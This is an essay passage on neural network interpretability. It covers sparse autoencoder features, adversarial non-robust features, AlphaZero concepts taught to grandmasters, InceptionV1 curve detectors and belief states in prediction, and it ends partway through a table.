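A single direction is an awkward way to represent a property that varies continuously and returns to where it began, such as the orientation of a curve. A network could represent orientation with two numbers that trace a circle, so that 0 degrees is (1, 0), 90 degrees is (0, 1) and 180 degrees is (−1, 0). A dictionary with four directions, one every 90 degrees, would describe 45 degrees as a mixture of two of them, while a dictionary with eight could give 45 degrees its own direction. Turning all eight by 10 degrees would give a dictionary that works just as well but shares no directions with the first. In that case, the circle is the network's own, but the number of directions and their positions come from the tool.

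InceptionV1's curve detectors seem to fit this picture. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) reports that the original units cover the orientations coarsely and leave gaps. A sparse autoencoder fills most of the gaps but uses a separate direction for each small range of angles. An autoencoder with multidimensional features represents the whole circle with one feature.

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, found curved arrangements for days, colours, ages and temperatures in the language model Llama 3.1 8B. Moving the activity smoothly from one value to the next, such as from Wednesday to Thursday, changed the model's output smoothly too, so the curves affect what the model does. The researchers suggest that curves could explain both unstable dictionaries and the brittle results of changing one feature at a time. For example, on the circle above,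 adding 3 to the first coordinate of the point at 90 degrees gives (3, 1), which is far from every orientation on the circle.

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) offers some support for this explanation. It reports that unstable features contribute little individually, while stable ones account for most of the dictionary's ability to reconstruct the activity and preserve the model's predictions. It also suggests that many unstable features belong to small groups of dimensions that recur, even though the individual directions do not. The fact that only a third of a dictionary recurs may therefore be less of a problem than it seems, at least for researchers who want the groups and not the exact directions.

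A larger dictionary may not help find rare features. In a simplified model, *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) shows that an autoencoder can slightly reduce its loss by cutting a common curve into ever smaller pieces. This might leave fewer directions for rare features.

Single directions could still be the right units even where a network's representation forms a curve. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) argues that ordinary features can be the building blocks of a curve, and rebuilds circular arrangements for dates and colours from dictionary features alone. Twelve of those features correspond to months, a favourable case because the calendar already divides the year into twelve. Hue and orientation have no such divisions, so splitting them into eight features rather than nine needs further justification.

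*Into the Rabbit Hull* proposes that features are regions instead of directions. On this hypothesis, the network's activity for an image patch is a sum of several weighted averages. One, for example, places the patch among animals, perhaps close to "rabbit", and another places it among colours. This idea has the advantage that it starts from the network's own arithmetic, since each part of a transformer's attention mechanism computes a weighted average and the network then adds the results. But the values being averaged change from image to image, so the arithmetic alone does not provide a fixed landmark for "rabbit". Fel and colleagues describe their experiments as compatible with the hypothesis, not as proof of it.

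### What interventions can establish

Defenders of sparse autoencoders can argue that, even if dictionaries are imperfect, many features are real because changing those features has predictable effects. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) treats each feature as a hypothesis to test in controlled experiments. *From Activation to Intervention* (2026) changes the strength of a feature and turns the altered activity back into an image. Strengthening a feature that stands for stripes should make the stripes clearer. But the result also depends on the program that draws the image, which could add details that usually accompany stripes.

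Interventions also need a comparison. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) compared fully trained autoencoders with baselines whose feature directions or activation patterns were restricted to random values. On a test of causal editing, the baselines scored 0.73 and the trained autoencoders 0.72. For interpretability, the scores were 0.87 and 0.90. A successful edit and a plausible name are therefore weak evidence that training found the right directions, although the trained features may still be meaningful.

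A feature that recurs across networks is less likely to be an accident of one training run. *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) trains a single dictionary for image networks with different architectures to find concepts they share. Shared features could reflect regularities in the images that every network has to handle. But a common dictionary also makes the tool more likely to describe different networks in the same terms, so finding the same features with separately trained dictionaries of more than one design would be stronger evidence.

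Suppose the dictionary contains the direction (0.6, 0.8), labelled "striped ball", where the first number stands for "striped" and the second for "round". If one later unit uses only the first number and another uses only the second, the network treats the two features separately, and only the dictionary combines them. If a later unit responds only when both are present, the network combines them too. Changing the combined direction would affect the network in both cases, so it can't distinguish them. To do that, a researcher would also need to change each number on its own, within its normal range, and follow the weights to later layers.

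By this standard, the directions for classes in a classifier's last layer are clearly the network's own. There is also good reason to think the circle of orientations is, because several tools find it in different forms, but there is no such reason for the individual slices. Dreyfus and Dreyfus were therefore right that researchers can invent features to fit a network's activity, but wrong if they meant that all the features researchers find are invented.

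The ball behind the screen may raise the same problem as the curves. It could be due back in one second, two seconds, or any time in between. If a dictionary for a video network had one feature for "back in one second" and another for "back in two", that wouldn't show that the network has two separate expectations. A researcher would also need to test balls due back after a second and a half, and see whether the activity moves smoothly from one feature to the other.

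## What if a network sees by features that people have no words for?

The ResNet unit that responds to both foxes' ears and church tops may be detecting a single property that nobody has named. Image networks do use some properties that people don't notice, and the best evidence comes from pictures made to fool the networks.

### Pictures with the wrong labels

An adversarial example is a picture altered very slightly to make a network mislabel it. In a well-known case, an invisible change made a network label a panda as a gibbon. Many researchers regarded such errors as quirks of the networks or accidents of the training data. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that the networks were relying on patterns that really do correlate with the labels, and that the alterations changed those patterns.

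They define a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number. For a task with two classes, labelled y = 1 and y = −1, a feature can have two properties:

```
useful:   the average of y · f(x) is above zero
robust:   it stays above zero even if an opponent makes the worst
          small change to every image
```

A non-robust feature helps to classify images, but small deliberate changes to an image can make it point to the wrong class. Suppose that photographs of dogs and cats have 10,000 pixels, with brightness from 0 to 1, and that the pixels are divided into white and black squares like a chessboard, one pixel per square. In dog photographs, pixels on white squares are 0.01 brighter than average and pixels on black squares are 0.01 darker. In cat photographs it is the other way round. Each pixel typically varies by 0.2 from one photograph to the next, so a single pixel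 is almost no help in telling dogs from cats. But the total brightness of the white squares minus that of the black squares averages 100 for dogs and −100 for cats, and if the pixels vary independently, it typically differs from those averages by only 20. Darkening each white square by 0.02 and brightening each black square by the same amount would turn a dog's 100 into −100, and few people would notice the change.

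Ilyas and colleagues tested whether real photographs contain useful patterns of this kind:

1. They trained a network on ordinary, correctly labelled images.
2. For each training image, they picked a new class and altered the pixels slightly until the network gave that answer.
3. They relabelled the image to match, so a picture that still looked like a dog might now have the label "cat".
4. They trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on ordinary images with the correct labels.

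In one version, the new class was chosen at random, and in the other it followed a fixed scheme, such as dog to cat and cat to ship.

| Training images | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, fixed new labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so guessing would give 10% accuracy. The last row has the lowest figures but is the most striking, because a network that had learned what people see in those pictures would have labelled ordinary dogs as cats and scored close to zero.

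### What later work disputed

The result with random labels could have another explanation, because the alterations might also have shifted visible features slightly towards the new class. *Robust Feature Leakage*, a published comment on the experiment, showed that this can happen. Ilyas and colleagues reply that it accounts for only a small amount of accuracy, and that it can't explain the result with fixed labels, where the visible features point to the wrong class.

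Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, trained a network on unaltered pictures whose labels were all wrong, and it too could classify ordinary images. He concludes that the original experiment is a special case of learning from another network's errors. The original result still means largely the same thing, because under the fixed scheme a picture's new label depends only on its old one. Whatever the second network learned about real cats must therefore have come from the altered pixels.

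Other critics showed that the explanation doesn't cover every adversarial example. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed alterations that fool one network but not others, and from which a new network learns nothing useful. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs", blind spots of one set of weights, but accepts that networks can learn from non-robust features even when the visible features indicate a different label. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether non-robust features are useful. Ilyas and colleagues had extracted them from networks that learned from labels, and a pattern that helps such a network may not help one that learns without labels, as DINOv2 does.

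The 2019 result therefore still supports the limited conclusion that ordinary photographs contain patterns that predict their labels but that people overlook. But people may not be completely blind to these patterns. Zhou and Firestone showed people several kinds of adversarial images and asked which label a computer would give each one. The participants did much better than chance.

### Real patterns and artefacts

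A pattern can be predictive without belonging to the things in the picture. The philosopher Cameron Buckner suggests that some non-robust features may be artefacts, systematic patterns produced by the way an instrument interacts with the world. Examples include lens flare in a camera and the changing pitch of a passing train's horn. The change in pitch misleads anyone who thinks the horn itself has changed, but someone who understands the effect can use it to work out the train's speed. Buckner advises finding out where a feature comes from before trusting or discarding it.

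Goh (2019) began to classify these features in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*. The chessboard pattern is what he calls an ensemble, in which many nearly useless features add up to a useful one. A containment joins a useful robust feature to a useless fragile one. For example, a number might combine the shape of an animal's ears with a meaningless speckle. The number predicts the label only because of the ears, but the speckle lets an attacker change it, so a network would lose nothing by using the ears alone. Ilyas and colleagues admit that their definition includes containments, but argue that networks trained on containments alone would have failed on ordinary images.

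Buckner also recommends checking whether a feature turns up with many different methods. Ilyas and colleagues found some evidence of this kind when they trained five network designs on the relabelled images. The designs that learned most from these images were also fooled most often by alterations made for the original network, which suggests that these designs pick up similar features. But different designs can share an artefact, just as different cameras all produce flare.

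A feature that people have no words for may be a real property of the world rather than an artefact. Many birds, for example, have four types of colour receptor, while most people have three, and the birds' plumage can contain contrasts that people can't see. These contrasts may help to explain how the birds choose mates.

### Doing the work of a concept

Boge (2024), in *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, asks what to call the internal states that respond to such features. He is reluctant to call them concepts, even on a modest definition that would allow animals to have concepts. On that definition, an animal must be able to recombine its representations. For example, a dog seems to have separate representations of two other dogs and of two roles if it treats one dog sometimes as a hunting partner and sometimes as a threat, and the other always as a threat.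 Concepts must also be fairly stable, open to revision, and usable when the thing they represent is absent.

Boge doubts that networks meet this standard, partly because of the kinds of mistakes they make. He proposes that they have functional concept proxies, which are parts of a network that give it abilities people would get from concepts, but that sometimes fail in ways that show they aren't concepts. A good candidate would be a dog detector that works as well as a person until someone changes the pixels too slightly for people to see.

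Some networks recognise fish by the fishermen's fingers, a proxy that stops working outside the collection of photographs they learned from. They have the same weakness as Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to the people around him. Boge is more interested in the opposite case, which he calls the Actually Smart Hans Problem. A network might succeed on new data because it has a proxy for a feature that no person has a concept of, and it could not explain the feature to anyone.

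His main scientific example is AlphaFold2, a network that predicts the shapes of proteins. In a 2020 competition, it matched the accuracy of laboratory measurements on about two thirds of the test proteins. This shows that scientists can predict something before they understand it, but it is weaker evidence that networks use features people have no words for. AlphaFold2 received information about evolution, physics and geometry that scientists already understood, and it might owe its success to combining many familiar features. To show that a network uses an unfamiliar feature, somebody has to extract that feature from the network.

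### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero learned

The program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without using any human games. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) found many strong correspondences between its internal representations and human chess concepts. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) looked for concepts that human players lack.

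AlphaZero combines a network with a search through possible moves. From a given position, the search picks one line of moves and rates others lower. Schut and colleagues compared the network's activity on the positions in these lines. They looked for a direction in that activity, using as few units as possible, on which each position in the chosen line scores at least as high as its counterpart in a lower-rated line. They also looked for directions on which the chosen line scores lower, since a good plan may involve avoiding something.

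The researchers filtered the many candidate concepts twice. For each concept, they first took an early version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than a fifth of the concept's example positions. They trained it on some of the examples, tested it on others, and dropped the concept if it couldn't learn it. This removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then kept only concepts whose directions were easier to rebuild from the network's activity during AlphaZero's own games than from its activity during human games, which removed 27.1% of the rest. About 17 in every 1,000 candidates passed both filters.

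Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then took part in a three-phase study. Each first solved puzzles based on three or four concepts. Next they saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, but with no names or explanations. Finally they solved new puzzles for the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
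|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 51. Results improved for eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed the same for three and got worse for two.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a good square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to attack from another square, which provoked a pawn move, then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn move weakened the black king enough to make a later queen sacrifice work. Another puzzle for the same concept involves a slow regrouping of pieces and a pawn advance in front of White's own king. Schut and colleagues suggest that both plans exploit the opponent's weaknesses for long-term aims, but concede that it is unclear exactly what the two have in common. The grandmaster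 who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterwards.

Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept because four players is a very small sample. They also mention that the middle phase may have prompted the players to look for stranger moves. A comparison group could have tested this. When they taught the early version of AlphaZero, they also trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games, and it learned much less from those. They did not give any grandmasters random positions, so the players may have learned something about AlphaZero's style in general rather than the particular concepts.

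The method finds concepts by comparing the network's activity at each position along a sequence of moves, after AlphaZero's search has found that sequence. It therefore doesn't show that the network's activity in the starting position contains the plan.

Other chess networks may be harder to describe in familiar terms. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied a transformer that plays at grandmaster level. They could decode concepts such as control of the centre from its early layers with up to 85% accuracy, but from its deeper layers with only 50 to 65%. They describe the deeper representations as alien, but the drop in accuracy is not enough to show that, because a network may also discard information about the centre after using it to choose a move.

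### What a missing name leaves open

People have no common word for the chessboard pattern in the dog photographs, but they can state an explicit rule for it in one sentence: add the white squares and subtract the black ones. A feature like this lacks only a name, which researchers could supply.

AlphaZero's concepts are harder to teach. So far, people can learn them only from examples, much as Dreyfus's expert driver learned the sound of a straining engine. These concepts support his view that words do not capture everything experts respond to. The direction that Schut and colleagues extracted picks out the relevant positions only when used with AlphaZero's network and search, so it is not yet an explicit rule, though there might be one that nobody has found.

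Replacing the chessboard with coin tosses gives a feature with no short description. For each of the 10,000 pixels, a coin toss decides whether dog photographs are slightly brighter or slightly darker there. The total still predicts the label just as well, and an invisible change can still reverse it. But for almost every series of tosses, the shortest statement of the rule is about as long as a list of all 10,000 results, which is the list of weights. The "highly abstract features" of Dreyfus and Dreyfus would be like this if they picked out irregular sets of inputs. So would whatever makes a network non-decomposable by nature, if anything does.

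A second network could learn the coin-toss pattern from labelled photographs as easily as the chessboard pattern, so we can't tell from the experiment with relabelled images which kind of feature the second network learned. Reading the weights may not settle it either, because a list of the chessboard's 10,000 signs with the pixels in a scrambled order would look just like a series of coin tosses.

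## Has part of an image network been rewritten as an explicit algorithm?

Researchers found enough structure in the weights of ten units in InceptionV1 that respond to curves to set new weights by hand and get units that behave similarly. These curve detectors are the strongest case for the view that part of a trained image network can be rewritten as an algorithm.

### What the ten units respond to

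The units are in an early layer called 3b. Each responds to curves, such as an arch or a bowl, that have a radius of about 60 pixels and face a particular direction. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) tested this in several ways in *Curve Detectors*, since any one test can mislead.

Feature visualisation produced curves every time, even when the researchers pushed for different kinds of image. They then looked at how unit 379 responds to photographs and found that it is active in only 11% of cases. Nick Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand, without seeing how strongly the unit responded to them, into curves, imperfect curves, curves facing another way and images with no curve. The images that activated the unit strongly were reliably curves, but many that activated it weakly were not.

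Weak responses are far more common than strong ones, so it matters how responses are counted. Suppose a unit responds to 90 images at strength 1 and to 10 images at strength 30. The strong responses are only 10% of the total but 300/390, or 77%, of the activity. Counted by activity, curves and imperfect curves made up 55% of unit 379's responses. Cammarata and colleagues attributed the rest to labelling errors and noise. They had some evidence for this, because when they calculated what each unit in the layer below contributed to a response, they often found a faint curve that the labels had missed. Still, 45% of the activity is a lot to attribute to labelling errors and noise.

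Drawn curves gave clearer results because the researchers could change one property at a time. The best drawings raised a unit's activity as much as 24 standard deviations above its average for photographs, and colour and brightness made little difference. Sharp angles activated the units less than curves did, and activity rose as the researchers rounded the corner. A barely visible change in a curve's direction or bend could shift the response by several standard deviations.

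Finally, the researchers rotated photographs that activated one unit. As that unit's response weakened, the unit for the next direction responded more strongly.

### How edges become curves

*Curve Circuits* (2021), by largely the same group, traced the units back to the pixels. According to Rohin Shah's summary in the Alignment Newsletter, the first units respond to edges, which the network combines into rough lines, then into cleaner lines and small early curves, and finally into the curves of layer 3b.

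The last step is the easiest to picture. A grid of 5 by 5 weights connects each early curve detector to each later one. When both prefer the same direction, Olah and colleagues found that the positive weights in the grid form the shape of the curve itself. When they prefer opposite directions, the weights along the curve are negative. In a simplified version for an arch, the relevant rows of the two grids might look like this:

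```
from early arch detectors      from early bowl detectors
    0  1  1  1  0                  0 -1 -1 -1  0
    1  0  0  0  1                 -1  0  0  0 -1
```

The negative weights are useful because early curve detectors also respond weakly to curves that face the opposite way. Suppose that an early detector responds with 1 to its own kind of curve, 0.3 to the opposite kind and 0.5 to a straight line. An arch passes through all five places that have weights, while a bowl or a level line passes through only the top three:

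```
                 arch detectors   bowl detectors   total   output
arch                5 × 1           -5 × 0.3        3.5     3.5
bowl                3 × 0.3         -3 × 1         -2.1     0
straight line       3 × 0.5         -3 × 0.5        0       0
```

The unit responds only to the arch because of the negative weights; without them, it would respond to all three. It adds up the evidence for this curve at each point along it and subtracts the evidence for the opposite curve.

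### One circuit in ten directions

The ten detectors are roughly rotated copies of one another, and so are the weights that lead into them. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, call this equivariance, which means that a change to the input produces a matching change in the activity:

f(g · x) = g · f(x)

Here x is the image, f(x) is the list of the detectors' activities, and g is a rotation, which turns the image on the left and moves each activity to the next detector in the list on the right. With four detectors spaced 90 degrees apart, an arch might produce the activities (5, 1, 0, 1). Turning the image by 90 degrees would produce (1, 5, 1, 0).

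This symmetry makes the description much shorter. If ten early detectors feed ten later ones, there are 100 pairs, or 2,500 weights at 25 per pair. If only the angle between the two detectors matters, ten grids of 25 weights are enough, which is 250 numbers plus a rule for rotating the grids. Shah estimates that symmetry reduces the amount to understand in the whole curve circuit by a factor of about 50.

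The symmetry is only approximate. The ten detectors leave two large gaps and some smaller ones in the range of directions. Other units that respond to two directions at once help fill these gaps. Olah and colleagues trained a network and forced half of its units to have 16 exact rotated copies. It classified images very badly because nobody had tuned it, but it learned its own versions of the curve detectors and several other families. This supports the idea that the families in InceptionV1 are imperfect versions of a real symmetry.

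The rotated copies are relevant to the upside-down face, which Beckmann and colleagues used to contrast networks with systems that could simply reverse a rotation. Nothing in the curve circuit performs a rotation. InceptionV1 learned a separate detector for each direction, and if training had left one out, the others could not have produced it. In that sense, the network has no general operation for orientation that it could apply to a face. But the detectors are related. One description covers all ten, and a later layer combines them into circle detectors, which respond to every direction.

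Rotated copies also become less common in the middle layers, where mirror-image pairs such as left-facing and right-facing dog snouts largely replace them. This is what one would expect from training on photographs, since dogs face both ways but are seldom upside down. A theorem in *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant* (2026) may help explain the pattern. It concerns networks whose overall behaviour has an exact symmetry. If the behaviour determines the weights closely enough, some choice of weights gives the same behaviour and makes every layer symmetric too. A network that gives a dog and its mirror image the same label comes closer to meeting this condition than one that must recognise dogs at every angle. The theorem therefore fits the mirrored snouts better than the ten curve detectors, whose symmetry must have some other source, perhaps that small curves in photographs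 face every way.

### Setting the weights by hand

The most demanding test was to rebuild the curve detectors by hand. Shah reports that one of the researchers chose the weights for a new network without looking at those of InceptionV1, using only the group's understanding of how edges become lines and lines become curves. The circuit has about 50,000 weights. *Curve Circuits* finds that the hand-made units respond similarly to the trained ones on drawings of curves across a range of radii and directions. Shah adds that the hand-made units are less robust to colours and textures.

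The hand-made circuit goes further than any of the logical rules for rooms and traffic signs, because it follows steps that researchers had already traced in the network's weights. Its 50,000 numbers are too many to read, but a person produced them from a description that fits in a paragraph, rather than copying them from the network. Each intermediate part also represents something that can be checked, such as a line at a certain angle.

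The replacement is only partial, however. Curves are easier to find in drawings than in photographs, which also contain fur, shadows and patterned backgrounds. The algorithm's weakness with colours and textures suggests that it leaves out some of what the trained units do. Some of the small weights that Olah and colleagues could not explain may be noise, but others may allow the trained units to find curves in photographs.

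Later work suggests that the group had also missed some detectors. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (Gorton, 2024) applied sparse autoencoders to the network's early layers and found additional curve detectors that fill gaps between the original ones. Some units that had seemed to respond to a mixture of things also separated into clearer features. The original study examined one unit at a time, so it could not find curve detectors that InceptionV1 spreads across several units. The new features are compatible with the algorithm, since a detector for a missing direction could work in the same way as its neighbours. But the count of ten now seems to reflect which detectors happened to have their own unit.

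Researchers also used the same methods to trace the circuit of a feature that nobody had named beforehand, which is arguably a harder test than curves. Olah and colleagues describe an unexpected family of units that respond to fine detail on one side and smooth areas on the other. These units probably help to find the edge of an object in front of a blurred background.

### Putting the algorithm in first

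The time this work takes is a problem. Cammarata and colleagues expected to spend a week on the curve detectors and spent months. An alternative is to start with an algorithm and let training adjust it, as Zhang, von Seeger and colleagues (2026) did in *Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks*, a study of textures such as gravel or woven cloth.

A network can correspond to an algorithm in two ways. Its layers may follow the algorithm's steps whatever the weights are, which explains the network's design but not what it has learned. Alternatively, its particular weights may correspond to particular operations. Ordinary training tends to destroy this second correspondence, because nothing keeps the weights near the values that match those operations.

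Their algorithm is the scattering transform. It passes small wave-shaped filters over an image, ignores the sign of each response, and averages the results over a large area. It then applies more filters to the unsigned responses from the first round and averages again. A single row of pixels shows why the sign has to go. Take two striped patterns, with bright pixels written as 1 and dark ones as −1, and a filter that subtracts each pixel's right-hand neighbour from it:

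```
pattern           filter response    average   average without signs
1 -1  1 -1 ...     2 -2  2 -2 ...       0               2
1  1 -1 -1 ...     0  2  0 -2 ...       0               1
```

The two averages are identical with signs and different without them. Moving the stripes by a pixel doesn't change either result. This suits textures, since a photograph of gravel still shows gravel if the stones are in different places. Zhang and colleagues assume that one photograph is large enough for such averages to identify the process that produced it.

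They designed the layers, the starting filters and the order of operations, so that before training the network computes the scattering transform exactly. The network then learned a final classifier, adjustments to the filters, and ways of combining colours. In some versions, training also carried a penalty for moving the weights away from their starting values:

penalty = λ × (distance from the starting weights)²

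They tested the network on four collections of images, including satellite photographs and pictures of materials. With very few training images, it was more accurate than the same network with a random start, the fixed transform, and a network that kept the filters fixed but learned other layers. The last of these overtook it as the number of training images grew on the collection least like pure textures. After training, the filters were still shaped like small waves.

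A small distance between two sets of weights doesn't guarantee that they do the same thing. The edge unit's 300 extra connections of weight 0.01 in the earlier example amount to a distance of only about 0.17, but together they can add 3 to the total. The shape of the trained filters is better evidence that the algorithm survived, although Zhang and colleagues claim only that the network roughly keeps its original interpretation.

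The study provides much weaker evidence about ordinary networks than the curve detectors do. InceptionV1 started from random weights and learned to detect curves without being explicitly trained to, whereas the texture network started with the algorithm that the researchers later found in it. Zhang and colleagues conjecture that image networks in general work by estimating statistics of whatever process produced an image, but their experiments show only that a network can retain an algorithm it starts with, not that it can learn one from scratch.

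### Three rules for tic-tac-toe

Even a complete success with curves might be little evidence that the same can be done for dogs or balloons. Lillicrap and Kording (2019) use two games to explain why in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* There are 255,168 possible games of tic-tac-toe, but a player who follows three rules never loses. Go seems to be different. People have long written instruction books about it, but no short set of rules has produced perfect play, and any small set leaves out much that would improve a player's game.

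The difference shows up in a graph of performance against the number of rules, with the most useful rules first. These figures are invented, with 100% standing for perfect play:

| Number of rules | 1 | 3 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game like tic-tac-toe | 70% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Game like Go | 10% | 17% | 25% | 40% | 55% | 70% | 100% |

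In the second game, the first ten rules get a player to 25%, but getting from 55% to 70% takes another 9,000. Each rule is true and useful, but there are too many for anyone to take in.

Lillicrap and Kording suspect that recognising objects is like this, because the world is full of facts that don't follow from one another. For example, balloons are made of rubber or foil, and children and clowns often hold them. No general principle implies these facts, so a network that has learned them has to store them. They also report that compression methods could not readily shrink networks trained on ImageNet below about 100,000 adjustable numbers, and that people could not understand even the shrunken networks.

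This claim differs from non-decomposability. If recognition is like Go, a full set of rules exists, and each added rule brings a description closer to the network. Non-decomposability means that the network can't be broken down into rules about things people perceive, so the description's agreement with the network would level off below 100% however many rules were added. NeSyFOLD's rules for rooms have a limit of this kind, because they can't distinguish two photographs that switch on the same filters. But that limit comes from the choice of symbols, and finer symbols could raise it. Showing that every possible choice of symbols has a limit would be much harder.

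Lillicrap and Kording's argument from Go relies partly on the enormous number of possible games, but a game with that many possibilities can still have a short solution. In one such game, two players start with two heaps of a million stones each and take turns removing as many stones as they like from one of the heaps. Whoever takes the last stone wins. The number of possible games is astronomical, yet the second player can always win by copying each move in the other heap. Long experience with Go is better evidence that it has no short solution, although it shows only that people haven't found a short set of rules.

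The findings about curve detectors and balloons can both be true of different parts of a network. Edges and curves look much the same everywhere, so a few rules and a rotation cover many cases. The later layers have to distinguish a thousand classes of object, and little of what they store about balloons would help describe what they store about dogs.

### A compact account at another level

One reply is that people already have a compact account of such networks. Lillicrap and Kording point out that fewer than 100 lines of code, which programmers understand, can define a network that learns to recognise objects. They recommend studying how networks learn instead of what they have learned. But the same code produces a different network if the training photographs show cells instead of dogs, so finding out what a particular network responds to also requires the photographs or the weights.

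A more ambitious reply is that a network might be summarised the way physics summarises a gas, whose temperature and pressure predict much of its behaviour even though nobody can list the positions of all its atoms. Lillicrap and Kording answer that this works for a gas because its atoms are interchangeable, whereas each cell in a brain may be unique. The ten curve detectors are not interchangeable either, but each is nearly a rotated copy of the next, which is why a short description works for them.

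Lillicrap and Kording also allow that somebody may one day find an "intermediate language" for trained networks. They say people should be able to use it to write a powerful network directly, without training. Two years later, *Curve Circuits* met that standard for one small part of a network. Its terms were lines, early curves, excitation along a curve and rotated copies. Nobody knows whether a similar vocabulary could cover a whole classifier, and the balloons are a reason to doubt that it would be short.

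### Finding circuits by computer

Analyzing ten units by hand took months, so nobody could work through a large network that way. *Automatic Discovery of Visual Circuits* (2024) therefore examines how a computer could find circuits, partly so that researchers can change the features a network uses to reach a decision. Its example of the manual approach is the car detector, which Olah and colleagues explained by looking at the three most heavily weighted units in the layer below.

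How much a weight contributes depends on its input as well as its size. A weight of 0.5 on an input of 4 contributes 2, while a weight of 3 on an input of 0.1 contributes only 0.3. The method in Andrade (2025) accounts for this by estimating how much each weight contributes to a chosen output unit, such as the one for a category of object, and averaging the estimate over several images. Four images per category were enough to give a stable ranking of the weights. The method then sets weights to zero, starting with the least important, and stops before the remaining circuit becomes too poor a substitute for the full network.

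An undated conference abstract, *Dissecting sparse circuits to high-level visual categories in deep neural networks*, reports that the circuits for some pairs of categories share less than 1% of their circuitry, while others share more than 99%. Some categories may therefore have a fairly separate part of the network to study. When two circuits are almost the same, the important differences must lie in a few connections or in how strongly the shared ones respond.

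These methods automate the search for the weights that matter, but somebody still has to work out what rule those weights compute, such as the rule for an arch. The methods also need a target to work back from, such as a classifier's output unit for a category, but a network that predicts video may have no single unit that represents when the ball will come out.

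## Can what a network expects next be written down exactly?

Dreyfus suggested that the activity already present in a network's hidden units might correspond to expectations. Computational mechanics, a mathematical theory of the limits of prediction, defines such expectations exactly, without referring to units. It groups pasts into predictive states, and two pasts belong to the same state if they give the same probabilities for every possible future.

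Three films each show a ball rolling behind a screen. In the first, the ball rolls slowly. In the second, it waits for a moment and then rolls just as slowly. In the third, it rolls fast. Once the ball has vanished, the first two films can continue in the same ways, so they are in the same predictive state even though their pasts differ. The third film is in a different state, even though its next frame shows the same screen and no ball.

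James Crutchfield and Karl Young introduced this idea in 1989, and *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) notes that researchers in reinforcement learning later arrived at it by another route. The definition has to cover every future, because the next step alone can hide a difference. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, give the example of a source that endlessly repeats a 0, a 1 and the result of a coin toss. Someone who starts watching at a random moment might see one of these pairs first:

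```
seen so far     next symbol          the symbol after that
0 1             0 or 1, 50% each     0 for certain
1 0             0 or 1, 50% each     1 with probability 75%
```

After 0 1, the next symbol must be the coin toss, and the symbol after that is always 0. After 1 0, the observer can't yet tell which of the two symbols was the coin toss. The next symbol is equally uncertain in both cases, but the predictive states differ.

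### Updating a belief

The coin-toss source is a hidden Markov model, which moves between hidden states and emits a symbol at each step. An observer sees only the symbols. The observer's belief, in the technical sense, is a list of probabilities, one for each hidden state, which a computer can update without believing anything in the ordinary sense.

For each symbol x, a table T(x) gives the probability that the source, starting from one state, emits x and moves to another. If the belief is b and the next symbol is x, the new belief is

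new b = b T(x) ÷ (the sum of the entries of b T(x))

Consider a source with two states, A and B. From A it emits a 0 and stays in A, or emits a 1 and moves to B, each with probability 1/2. From B it always emits a 0 and returns to A:

```
T(0)      to A   to B          T(1)      to A   to B
from A    1/2     0            from A     0     1/2
from B     1      0            from B     0      0
```

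In the long run, this source spends two thirds of its time in A, so the starting belief is (2/3, 1/3). If the first symbol is a 0, the entry for A becomes 2/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 1 = 2/3, and the entry for B becomes 0. Dividing by their sum gives (1, 0), so the source is certainly in A. If the first symbol is a 1, the entries are 0 and 1/3, and the new belief is (0, 1).

After one symbol, the observer always knows the state. Three rules therefore describe everything that an ideal observer expects:

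- Before the first symbol, expect a 0 with probability 2/3.
- After a 0, expect a 0 or a 1 with equal probability.
- After a 1, expect a 0 for certain.

These rules also cover distant futures, because each predicted symbol leads to the next rule. The anticipatory structure of a network that predicts this source perfectly fits in three lines.

### An equation without a list

A small change makes the list endless. Let A always emit a 0, after which the source stays in A or moves to B with equal probability. From B, let it emit a 0 and stay, or emit a 1 and return to A, again with equal probability. A 1 still shows that the source is in A. But each 0 after that leaves the observer a little more confident that it has moved to B:

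```
zeros since the last 1        0       1        2        3        4
probability of A              1      1/2      1/3      1/4      1/5
probability of B              0      1/2      2/3      3/4      4/5
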